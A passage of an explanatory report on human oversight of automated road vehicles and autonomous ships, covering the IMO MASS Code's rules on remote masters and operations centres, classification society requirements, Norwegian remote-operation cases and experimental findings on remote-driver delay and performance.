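That could change if NHTSA draws on the document for its new guidance. According to Sidley, the agency has announced a $5 million data partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which runs AVSC. The partnership brings the agency closer to the companies that wrote the best practice. NHTSA could ask them for the records behind their recommendations, including how often assistants answer late or wrongly.

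The Ohio Department of Transportation study, which the Federal Highway Administration is sponsoring, might provide a more independent view. The consultancy Kittelson and Associates is examining the technical, operational and legal problems of remote assistance and remote driving. The budget of about $268,000 may pay for a good survey of laws and practices but probably not for experiments with remote staff. The researchers began in February 2026 and expect to finish in February 2027, while NHTSA is still taking comments on its guidance.

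## What does the international code for autonomous ships require of the people in charge?

Road treaties require a vehicle to have a driver, but maritime treaties require a ship to have a whole crew, with ranks, watches and hours of rest, and they assume that the crew is on board. Governments acknowledge this in the preamble to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. A crewless ship therefore raises the question of whether people ashore can perform duties the treaties assign to people on board. It may also be days from port when something breaks, which makes it harder to retrieve than a road vehicle.

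### Duties written for a crew

Three treaties contain the main duties.

Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The duty falls on the vessel rather than a named person, which supports the case for letting cameras and microphones keep the look-out. But "as well as" suggests that instruments supplement human senses, and governments have not amended the rule to clarify this.

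The safety convention SOLAS obliges governments to ensure that their ships have enough competent crew. In heavy traffic or poor visibility, a ship on automatic steering must be able to return to manual steering immediately. A master who learns that people are in distress at sea must go to help them if the ship can. The company may not stop the master from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety.

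The convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW) applies to people who serve on board. The officer in charge of the navigational watch must be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. The officer may be the only look-out in daylight if conditions are safe, but not at night. Watchkeepers must normally have at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours.

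A flag state can relax some of these duties under SOLAS, which lets it exempt ships with novel features or accept an equivalent arrangement. COLREG allows exceptions for matters such as the position of lights on unusual vessels, but none for the look-out. IMO leaves that rule unchanged, because autonomous and remotely operated ships must comply with COLREG and have no privilege over conventional ships. Even if the flag state certifies the cameras, a court hearing a collision case could still find that they were not a proper look-out.

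### Which ships, and in what mode?

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. It covers cargo ships to which SOLAS applies, broadly those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or ships on non-commercial government service. The committee invited governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

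A ship is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform, so a ship with modern automation is not necessarily a MASS. The Code also applies only where the flag state considers following the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, so two flag states could reach different conclusions about identical ships.

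Three IMO committees began to examine autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Their early work sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. Under the MASS Code, which has no such scale, the company seeking approval describes each function separately. For each phase of the voyage, it states whether the function is autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs it, who supervises it, and whether the supervisor is on board or ashore. This takes more work than assigning a single number, but it avoids the main complaint about the SAE levels, that they combine what the system does with what the person must do.

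The Code has three parts. Part I sets out its scope and definitions, and Part II contains principles that apply to every MASS, including most of the provisions about people. Part III is *goal-based*, which means that it starts from an aim and works down to ways of meeting it. The chapter on navigation shows how this works:

1. The *goal* is safe navigation.
2. One *functional requirement* is that people can override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation.
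3. The *expected performance* is an override that is simple to operate, is independent of the system it controls and takes effect immediately.

A ship can satisfy a functional requirement by meeting all the expected performances under it, or by combining them with existing IMO rules. Few provisions contain numbers, but one requires companies to keep operating data for at least 30 days.

The Code is voluntary, so it uses "should" throughout. A flag state that applies the Code can still refuse a certificate to a ship that does not meet its provisions.

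### A human master in every mode

Everyone responsible for operating a MASS should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it and override it. IMO adds that these people should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. That is stricter than the rule for a Level 4 car, whose staff may be busy elsewhere while it drives. A MASS needs both a safe state it can reach by itself and a person ready to step in. That person should have "ample time" to understand the situation before stepping in. The Code doesn't specify how much time, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 gives a car's fallback user at least ten seconds.

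Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society with an interest in certifying such ships, but the provisions on oversight support this description.

Every MASS should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work in a remote operations centre (ROC) if the ship has no "crew or persons on board", but otherwise should be on the ship. A company that keeps three engineers on board to look after the machinery therefore can't move the master ashore.

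The table applies this rule to an invented container ship.

| Part of the voyage | People on board | Who navigates | Where the master should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | A harbour crew | The crew | On board |
| Open sea | Nobody | The system, supervised from ashore | Remote operations centre |
| Repair at anchor | Two technicians | Nobody, but an operator ashore keeps watch | On board, if one reads the rule literally |
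| Approach to the next port | Nobody | A remote operator | Remote operations centre |

IMO counts visiting maintenance technicians as third parties who take no part in operating the ship, but it makes no exception for them in the rule about having a master on board. The rule is even harder to apply to survivors, because a crewless ship that rescues people from the water immediately has persons on board without a master. The chapter on search and rescue evidently allows for this, since it provides a way for survivors to talk to the ROC. Flag states will have to read the rule less literally, at least in an emergency.

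### Can one master have several ships?

Several masters may command a ship on one voyage, but only one at a time, which suits an office that works in shifts. Each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking over.

The Code doesn't limit a master to one ship. It allows a ROC to operate several, and its rules on alerts provide for workstations that show more than one ship. The closest it comes to a limit is a provision that, when an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with three ships could do this for one of them but would struggle to do it for two at once, and a storm or satellite failure can affect all three. A flag state that lets one person command several ships would need to know who takes over the others in an emergency.

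The delegation of a remote master's duties is also unresolved. On a conventional ship, the master sleeps near the bridge and the officer on watch calls if in doubt. A remote master who has gone home is harder to call back, but remains responsible unless another master has taken command. The committee decided in May that it did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties at this stage, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A company can avoid the problem by employing enough masters to cover every shift, though this reduces the savings from moving the job ashore.

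Existing legal definitions of a master fit a remote master reasonably well. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master without stating where that person must be, and STCW defines the master simply as the person who has command. Jurisdiction is more difficult. If a Philippine citizen in a Norwegian office commands a Panamanian ship that collides with another on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state (Panama) or the master's own country (the Philippines) to prosecute the master. If the article applies to remote masters, Norway could not prosecute the master, even for a mistake made in Norway.

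The MASS Code has to conform to UNCLOS and doesn't address this case. The IMO's Legal Committee has a separate work plan on autonomous ships. At the May session, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability (where victims don't have to prove fault) for highly autonomous ships. The adopted preamble doesn't mention liability.

### The office ashore

Under the IMO code, a ship's certification also covers its remote operations centre (ROC). The centre should have a certificate for each maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) it operates, and surveyors should test whether the ship and the centre work together. UN vehicle regulations have no equivalent requirements.

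The centre also needs a *minimum safe manning document* for each ship, which officially states the posts that must be filled. The document should allow for normal operation, system failures, emergencies, fatigue and rest. A centre that runs several ships should also have a master plan for its watches, approved by each ship's flag state.

The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, the company must submit a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines, detailed enough for the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind its approval. Officials could use these provisions to set a sensible limit, but they would need good evidence on workload, because otherwise they would have little more than the company's own analysis.

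The owner may hire a separate company to run the centre. That company can have its own safety management system, but that system must supplement the ship's, and the centre's certificate should make the relationship clear. The code addresses outsourced staff more directly than the UN vehicle regulations do.

Remote operators may keep a watch without being on board, or share it with a crew if the lines of authority are clear. Only one place may control a function at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre should show which one is in control. The safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority, which may be harder to exercise in an office with a fleet manager nearby than on a bridge at sea.

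The Code also provides that watchkeeping duties should "maintain operational attentiveness". It does not specify how, although keeping someone attentive while a ship crosses an ocean by itself is probably the hardest part of the job.

IMO asks designers to limit the number of alerts, especially urgent ones, and to give no more than one for each situation if practicable. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts, which prevents a colleague from clearing a warning that the responsible person has not seen. The master should receive alerts at all times. An operator who is busy with one ship should be able to pass another ship's alerts to a different workstation.

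The general provisions on alerts set no time limit for a response. The fire chapter comes closest to setting one, since an unacknowledged fire alarm should set off a second alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship.

### When the connection fails

The Code distinguishes the *operational design domain* of a single system from the *operational envelope* of the whole ship. The envelope describes what the ship can do safely, where, in what weather and with how much connectivity. A lost connection can lead to several outcomes.

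1. One link fails. The ship should have enough redundancy to keep its full communication capacity after a single failure.
2. A system leaves its design domain, but the ship as a whole remains within its envelope. This is a *degraded state*, and the voyage can continue.
3. The ship can't stay within its envelope. It enters a *fallback state*, which the company has defined and assessed in advance.
4. The fallback isn't enough, and a contingency plan begins.

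The company proposes the fallback states, and the flag state decides whether to accept them. In a fallback state, a ship might slow down, hold its position or head for open water. Anchors should work by remote command or automatically. But anchors are useless in deep water, and a ship that stops in a shipping lane endangers others, so a ship may need more than one fallback state available at any time, depending on the risk assessment.

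When the connection to the ship is lost completely, the master is still responsible for the ship "at all times" but cannot intervene. The Code includes both this responsibility and a fallback for such an outage, but doesn't explain how they fit together. It seems fair to hold the master responsible for earlier decisions, such as approving a route through an area with poor coverage. But the navigation system is supposed to get the master's approval before it changes the voyage plan, which it can't do while disconnected. If bad weather blocks the route, the ship must rely on a fallback that somebody approved before it sailed.

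Meanwhile, COLREG continues to apply. A ship that can't manoeuvre may show the two red lights of a vessel not under command, but one that can still steer itself must give way as usual.

IMO requires the connection to be good enough for safe operation. It mentions bandwidth, reliability and delay but sets no limits for them. According to IMO, some participants argued in May that the Code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight system like the one for maritime distress communications.

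The master must still help people in distress when the law requires it, even if there is no crew aboard to lower a ladder. The ship should therefore have a rescue plan, equipment that people can use without a crew's help, and somewhere safe for them to stay. An exhausted swimmer may not be able to climb aboard alone, but a ship without a crew can at least relay the distress call, stand by and direct others to the place.

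### Who is qualified to be a remote operator?

IMO defines a remote operator as a "qualified person" who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC). Operators need at least the qualification that the STCW Convention requires, plus additional training in remote operation and familiarisation with the particular ship and centre. If the ship has a crew on board, operators should train with them for emergencies. But there is no syllabus or required number of hours for the additional training, and no international certificate for remote operators.

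Another provision weakens the link with STCW, since under it the flag state "may" consider that convention's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in a ROC. A strict flag state could cite this wording to demand a full master's certificate and simulator training from every remote master, while a more lenient one could cite it to argue that it has discretion over how the standards apply ashore.

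The flag state may also treat the ROC as a location "directly associated" with the ship's bridge. The phrase comes from the STCW rule about the officer on watch, so an office hundreds of miles away could legally count as something like a chartroom. One delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of these centres to decide this yet, according to IMO, but the working group kept the provision. This legal fiction lets the watchkeeping rules apply ashore before governments amend STCW. However, a chartroom is useful mainly because the officer can step out of it and look, which someone in the ROC can't do.

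The committee agreed on three steps for training, certification and watchkeeping. The high-level provisions in the voluntary Code come first, guidance will follow over the next few years, and mandatory standards will come later in a suitable IMO instrument. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal on how people and automation interact. Training for operators of the first commercial ships to use the Code may therefore vary by flag state.

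### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

The committee has revised its plan more than once. According to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies, one revision scheduled the adoption of the voluntary code for the 110th session, in June 2025, and the start of the mandatory code for 2032. MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* reports that a later revision moved adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026 but kept 2032 for the mandatory code. The current dates come from IMO (2026).

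| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Adoption of the voluntary code |
| 1 July 2026 | Voluntary code takes effect |
| 14–18 December 2026 | Committee considers a framework for an experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work starts on the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | Mandatory code enters into force |

The *experience-building phase* is a period in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework for this phase. The committee's next session starts on 14 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). As of early December, the Code had therefore been in effect for five months without an agreed way to report on it.

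Under the draft instructions for that session, a working group would develop the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. It would also tell the IMO's specialised sub-committees which parts of the Code to review. The template matters most for human oversight because, if it covers only accidents and equipment failures, the committee will learn little about how many ships an operator handled, how quickly they answered an alert or how often a master had to intervene.

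Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. SOLAS amendments normally enter into force every four years, so a code that misses the July 2030 deadline would usually have to wait until 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

There may be little experience to build on by 2028. IMO says that few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, though trials are increasing. The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, uses four vessels and two ROCs. Trials this small can reveal awkward handovers and confusing alerts, but they can't show how often rare emergencies happen.

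### Why start with a voluntary code?

This lack of experience is also the best argument for a voluntary start. A fixed limit set now on delay or on ships per operator would be based on a few trials, and a treaty amendment takes years to correct. The IMO presents the voluntary period as a chance for governments to test the Code before they make it binding. It took a similar approach with gas-fuelled ships, which had interim guidelines from 2009 and a mandatory code from 2017. The goal-based part of the Code also allows different designs, from a ferry-sized coastal vessel to a bulk carrier with remote machinery control.

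The drawback is that much depends on the flag state, which the shipowner chooses. In May, participants pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Some of the largest ship registers belong to developing countries. Other states do not have to agree with the flag state, and one reiterated in May that it has the right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters. A company may therefore need the agreement of the countries at both ends of a route as well as its flag state, which should discourage the least rigorous approvals.

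Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) offered a new draft of the whole chapter. Three seafarers' organisations joined four governments in the March 2025 proposal: the International Transport Workers' Federation, the shipmasters' federation IFSMA and the Nautical Institute.

The adopted Code still requires a human master and sets STCW as the minimum standard for remote operators, but it does not address jobs. According to the IMO, the Cook Islands said in May that the draft gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

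The supply of remote operators also depends on jobs at sea. The MASS Code lets a flag state count experience in a ROC towards renewing a seafarer's certificate, but people normally need time at sea to earn one. If crewless ships become common, fewer junior officers will get that time, and companies will have fewer experienced people to put in charge ashore.

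## Which class rules and national guides fill in the details for ships?

Under the MASS Code, an operator should have "ample time" to understand a situation before stepping in. A surveyor can't test that without a specific number of seconds and a description of the test. Classification societies address this for the ships they certify, and national agencies address it for the smaller vessels that the Code leaves out. They usually ask the owner to propose a number, defend it and then demonstrate it, rather than setting one themselves.

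### From a goal to a test

Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) used a goal-based structure nine years before the MASS Code, with functional objectives and performance requirements under each goal. The following invented example shows how such requirements could look for a small survey vessel that may lose contact with its operators.

1. **Goal:** the vessel does not endanger others at any point in its voyage.
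2. **Functional objective:** it reaches a safe state by itself if it loses contact with the shore.
3. **Performance requirement:** it does so within the time and distance stated in its *concept of operations*, the owner's description of what the vessel will do, where, and with which people.
4. **The owner's figures:** after 60 seconds without contact, the vessel stops and holds its position to within 20 metres.
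5. **Test:** a surveyor cuts the link at sea and measures both.

At eight knots, this vessel travels about 250 metres in the 60 seconds before it reacts, which may be harmless in open water but reckless in a harbour entrance. The surveyor can confirm that the vessel does what the owner promised, but the risk assessment is where the 60-second delay is judged to be sensible or not. The most important decision about oversight is therefore made before the vessel goes to sea.

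### How a society approves a novel ship

DNV uses a process called concept qualification for ships that don't fit existing regulations and therefore need a flag state's explicit consent. DNV's *Autoremote vessels* and *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describe the main elements of the process.

1. The owner submits the concept of operations, together with the principles for the ship's safety, design and maintenance.
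2. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong. DNV then follows up each risk so that there is a record of how the owner dealt with it.
3. A separate *system qualification* examines whether each new technology suits the planned operation.
4. The owner sets out a strategy for testing, and DNV reviews the reports.
5. The flag state decides whether the ship is at least as safe as a conventional one.

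DNV can also assess a pilot phase separately because, as one of its engineers put it, some developers don't know what they will build until they have "tried and failed a bit". Early in a project, a society may issue an *approval in principle*, which means it sees no fundamental obstacle to the concept. This approval does not give a ship permission to sail. The Maritime Executive's *ABS Approves Advanced Remote Operation Management Technology from SHI* reports that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued one to Samsung Heavy Industries for remote operation technology.

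A ship that passes can receive a *class notation*, a code on its certificate that records its special features. On 1 January 2025, DNV introduced the AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, with separate notations for navigation, engineering, safety and other operations. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* gives the example of a ship with AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). On part of the voyage, the ship's navigation system offers decision support (DS), and a person decides whether to follow its advice. On other parts, the system has supervised autonomy (SA), so it acts without waiting for consent while an operator sees what it is about to do and can stop it. The machinery is under remote control (RC). Hybrid control (HC) means that both the crew and people elsewhere can operate the ship.

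The notation in the American Bureau of Shipping's (ABS) *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) shows how often operators supervise a function. For example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) means autonomous navigation supervised periodically by operators both on board and ashore. ABS determines a risk category from the level of supervision and the consequences of a failure. Its notation gives more information about human oversight than DNV's letters, which show who can intervene but not how often they check.

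However, ABS assesses functions rather than crewless ships. Its document excludes maintenance, incident handling and crewing requirements, and ABS considers fully uncrewed vessels case by case. A ship could therefore hold the notation for autonomous navigation before ABS had examined whether it could operate without a crew.

### What do the societies ask of the office and its staff?

| | Description of oversight | Remote operations centre | Operators |
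|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | Mode of operation and location of control | Functional requirements for the centre and its connection | Separate competence standard and certification scheme |
| ABS | Frequency of supervision, on board and ashore | Requirements for the operator's station, with tests at the start and surveys later | Crewing of uncrewed ships left out |
| Lloyd's Register | Concept of operations | Goals and performance requirements for the control system | Government guidance, for small vessels certified in the UK |

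The French and Japanese classification societies, Bureau Veritas and ClassNK, have their own guidelines. Bureau Veritas grades automation, control on board and remote control separately. ClassNK's 2020 guidelines use ideas from road vehicles, including the operational design domain and the fallback.

DNV has gone furthest on competence. Its *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* presents a competence standard for operators (ST-0324) and a recommended practice for certifying them (RP-0323). The standard covers navigation, machinery, emergencies, managing the people and equipment in the control centre, working with automated systems, and speaking to third parties on the ship's behalf. The 2022 edition, listed under DNV's *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021), identifies only a "suggested minimum level" of knowledge and skills, so a flag state that wants a binding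 requirement has to impose one itself.

DNV's *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) requires candidates to build up competence, spend time in a centre, pass an assessment and later renew their certificate. The certification body may accept documented experience from another industry in place of the time in a centre, case by case. This exception is probably necessary because the occupation is new and so few people have worked in such a centre. But an air traffic controller, for example, would know how to watch several moving craft on a screen and very little about how a loaded ship behaves in a crosswind.

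DNV wrote the standard with Kongsberg Maritime, the shipping group Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Kongsberg and Wilhelmsen own Massterly, which runs a remote operations centre, so an early employer of these operators helped define what they must know, much as Aurora helped define remote assistance for trucks. The arrangement is more balanced than AVSC's because the flag authority took part. Another starting point is the set of competence tables that Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) drew up for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*.

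Even a qualified operator can fail in a badly designed control room. *CRIOP* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is a method for checking whether a control centre can cope with every mode of operation, including emergencies. The method comes from the offshore oil industry, and the 2025 edition adds material on controlling several facilities from one room and on experience with remote operations. SINTEF reports that the method has been used on Estelle, an autonomous ferry in Stockholm.

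### Small vessels, rivers and national rules

**United Kingdom.** Annex 2 of the third edition of the Workboat Code applies to remotely operated vessels under 24 metres long with nobody on board. They need a certificate to operate in UK waters (Marine Technology News, *LR Authorized to Certify Remotely Operated and Unmanned Vessels*, 2025). Lloyd's Register certified the first, a hydrogen-powered vessel called Pioneer, in August 2025 (Lloyd's Register, *Leading the way in unmanned marine systems*).

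The rules for remote operators are less settled. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 Information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* is guidance that owners should use when deciding what qualifications their operators need. The agency is still working on national standards for certification, training and competence. The requirements for the vessel came first, as did those for the vehicle in ISO's documents on driverless shuttles.

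The British industry also has a voluntary code of practice. The Society of Maritime Industries edition has chapters on running a remote operations centre, communications, situational awareness and inland waterways. It is useful to companies that have to write their own procedures, but they can't obtain a Workboat Code certificate by following it.

**Norway.** A 2020 circular from the Norwegian Maritime Authority covers automated functions meant for uncrewed or partly uncrewed operation. It builds on an IMO circular about approving alternatives to existing rules. The Authority asks for a concept of operations, risk analyses and third-party verification. DNV says it based its own guideline on the same IMO circular and often acts as the third party, so an owner can use much of the same paperwork for both the Authority and DNV.

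The U.S. Coast Guard's 2022 policy on testing covers "human-supervised" trials, in which a qualified crew stays on board and can take over, so it supports the development of remote control but does not cover running a ship without people. In an August 2026 notice, which does not replace formal regulations, the Coast Guard welcomed the MASS Code as a source of operational insight.

The five-country Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. They closely follow SAE's levels, with the boatmaster in place of the driver. Several levels can include remote control, and the authorities may set conditions for it. The river's ordinary rules are still written for vessels with a crew on board, so the commission treats departures from them as pilot projects.

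These regimes use different words for similar things. ISO's technical specification 23860, the 2022 vocabulary for autonomous ship systems, is meant to reduce the confusion. It calls a process autonomous if automation can control it without human help under certain conditions. By this definition, a fully crewed ship can have an autonomous system, and a ship with nobody on board may have none. The vocabulary sets no performance requirements, so a Norwegian owner and a British official can use it to discuss the same fallback, but not to determine how good that fallback must be.

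### How Reach Remote 1 came to sail alone

Reach Remote 1 is an uncrewed 24-metre Norwegian vessel that surveys and inspects equipment on the seabed. Taylor's *REACHing new waters* reports that the offshore company Reach Subsea ordered it from Kongsberg Maritime in April 2022, when the designers did not yet know how the IMO would treat such a vessel. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw its sea trials.

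From April 2025, Reach Remote 1 did commercial work under remote control, with a support vessel nearby so that people could watch it directly. In October, the authority issued a permit to operate without the support vessel, with technical validation by DNV. Kongsberg Maritime quotes the project's vice president, who calls removing the support vessel "a hard-fought victory" after extensive reporting and risk assessments. On 11 October, Reach Remote 1 left for a Shell gas field unaccompanied.

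Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025) describes the permit as the start of the final phase towards full certification, and states that the vessel has proved at least as safe as a crewed one. Six months is a short time to prove that, since serious accidents are rare on crewed ships too. The trial was better at finding ordinary problems, such as gulls nesting on the satellite antennas and interrupting the connection.

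Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship, has taken a more gradual route. In 2024 DNV gave approval in principle for moving the chief engineer's work on this ship and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, to an office in Horten. The engineer sees a summary of all three and switches to a "high attention mode" when one needs help. Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval later that year, but the first full approval came in July 2025. The table combines the two projects and takes the engineering project's dates from WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

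| Date | Step | Oversight from shore | People at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Approval in principle for the engineering project | Tests with three vessels | Crews, including chief engineers |
| April 2025 | Reach Remote 1 starts commercial work | Remote control | Observers on a support vessel |
| July 2025 | Approval for the engineering project | One vessel | Bridge crew |
| October 2025 | Extension of that approval | Two vessels per operator | Bridge crews |
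| October 2025 | Permit for Reach Remote 1 to sail alone | Remote control | None |
| February 2026 | Trial in the engineering project | Three vessels for one operator | Bridge crews |

In each project, the authority had a period in which remote oversight could fail while people were still close enough to help. The owners paid for a second vessel in one case and duplicate staff in the other. Yara Birkeland's separate trial of autonomous sailing was due to finish by the end of 2024 but overran, and the crew still moored the ship by hand, according to Yara. A technician who oversaw the three vessels in February said that dialogue with the crew made the work possible, which suggests that moving the engineer ashore is much easier than moving the whole crew.

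Approval in one country didn't cover operation in others. The Australian authority issued two certificates for the sister vessel, Reach Remote 2, one for the company's procedures and one for both the vessel and its remote operations centre, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*. In the UK, Reach Remote 1 needed a letter of approval. The British agency reviewed the vessel's concept, risk management and verification, and accepted that it was at least as safe as the international rules require, according to Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations*. Seven countries around the North Sea have signed a memorandum intended to make such approvals easier.

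### Can a society be strict with its customers?

A shipowner chooses a classification society and pays it. If one society requires an operator for every two ships and another accepts one for every four, the owner has a reason to prefer the second. In this small market, DNV also writes the rules, verifies projects for flag states and certifies the centres that examine operators. According to DNV's *About us*, members of its approval team take part in the IMO's discussions as advisers to a flag state. This keeps their knowledge up to date, but the official who is supposed to supervise DNV may be relying on its advice.

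One reply is that the flag state makes the final decision, not the classification society. According to Kongsberg, for example, the Norwegian Maritime Authority ultimately decides when Yara Birkeland may sail without a crew. The Norwegian cases support this reply, because DNV was involved in both projects from an early stage, yet the Authority still required months of work beside a support vessel and extended the engineering approval one step at a time. But a register with few specialists would find it harder to question a society's report, and might have authorised the same society to issue the certificates.

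Flag states also face commercial pressure. The Norwegian authority told Fafo, a research institute, that ferry companies win tenders largely on price and therefore challenge established crewing levels. Fafo was studying conventional ferries, but the pressure is likely to be similar for remote operation, where the savings also come largely from crewing.

The other reply is that societies work to common rules. IACS, their association, sets minimum requirements for its members and has a procedure for ships that change society, so an owner can't avoid overdue repairs just by switching. ABS's document on remote control incorporates IACS's requirements on cyber resilience. The IMO also audits the societies' own rules. In May 2026 it confirmed that the rules of all twelve IACS members still met its goals, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*.

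That audit covers only the construction of bulk carriers and oil tankers. Class societies agree much less about remote operation. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, several of whom work for DNV, describe "inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations" and present AROS as a way to bridge the gaps. AROS can make one society's expectations clearer, but it can't align them with those of ABS, which describes supervision differently. The IMO could audit rules for remote operations centres as it audits rules for hulls, but it would first need a mandatory code to audit them against. Until then, two societies can meet every common requirement and still accept different workloads for the same operator.

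## How well do remote overseers perform, and how many vehicles can one person handle?

Classification societies have little research to draw on when agreeing on an operator's workload. Experiments show fairly clearly how video delay affects a person steering remotely. There is less evidence on how quickly operators can understand a scene they have just joined or how many vessels they can watch at once, and almost none on how well they perform in the last hours of a long shift. Few of the experiments had more than 30 participants, so real incidents are an important part of the evidence.

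### Driving with a delayed picture

Suppose a remote driver's connection adds a delay of 250 milliseconds between an event on the road and the car's response. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the car travels about 3.5 metres during that delay, roughly the length of a small car. The driver's own reaction time adds to this distance.

People partly compensate for delay by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steering a mobile robot drove more slowly as the delay grew, but their accuracy still fell. The first statistically significant drop came between 200 and 300 milliseconds, a range described there as a critical threshold. Judging by its statistics, however, the study had only ten participants, so it may have missed smaller losses of accuracy at shorter delays.

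Real connections can easily exceed that range. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured about 100 milliseconds from the operator to the vehicle over a wireless network and 300 milliseconds in the other direction. The vehicle also adds delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving and found that the lag was usually low but could reach 750 milliseconds. That figure includes the time the steering system took to react, which a limit on network delay alone would not cover.

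According to the 5G study, its system is safe below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a vehicle travels more than four metres in 750 milliseconds, which seems a lot near pedestrians. At 6 km/h, the limit that ISO 7856 sets for remotely driven shuttles, it would travel 1.25 metres.

The best evidence from real traffic comes from Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*. They studied 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas from a control station, with a safety driver in each car. The trainees covered 14,292 kilometres between August 2023 and December 2024, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph. The safety drivers had to correct the trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres.

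Most of these mistakes were not dangerous. In 104 cases the car would have broken a minor traffic rule or made other road users react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases involved a significant chance of damage to the car. The trainees made most of their mistakes early on, when they often braked late for signs or reacted too slowly to other road users. The rate of interventions dropped steeply over the first 400 kilometres and levelled off by about 500.

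Braking was the hardest part of the job, according to a survey of 19 remote drivers. They could not feel the car slow down, and had to judge speed and distance from a screen. One learned to release the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary.

The results give a regulator some basis for requiring several hundred kilometres of supervised practice. Without a comparison group of conventional drivers, they don't show that remote driving is as safe as ordinary driving. Hans works for Vay, which runs the service, and the count of 183 leaves out technical failures. A service that also runs at night and in the rain would probably have more trouble.

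### Which of these findings apply to advice?

Remote assistants don't use the pedals, so the findings on braking and steering do not apply to them. This is a reason to prefer remote advice to remote driving when the vehicle can act on advice. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents an interface for giving the vehicle commands instead of steering it. It argues that people far from a vehicle find it very hard to judge speed, acceleration and gradients, and that delay will remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future.

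Delay matters less for remote assistance than for remote driving if the vehicle is stationary or checks its own path before it moves, but a poor camera view is a problem for both. Hans and Adamy cite research on low video quality, unnatural camera angles and the difficulty of judging size on a screen. Misjudging the gap beside a lorry may lead a remote driver to scrape it, or an assistant to approve a path that is too narrow. Training on what the cameras distort would therefore make sense for both, but assistants would not need the kilometres of driving practice.

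### Joining a scene cold

A remote operator who connects after a request for help has to work out from the screen what a driver watching the road would already know, such as that the van ahead has just dropped off a parcel and that a child is on the pavement. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), the remote operator must quickly understand the situation from video, vehicle data and maps, whether the job is to steer or only to choose a manoeuvre. Partly for this reason, the operator deals with one vehicle at a time, while a fleet manager who makes no safety-critical decisions looks after the rest.

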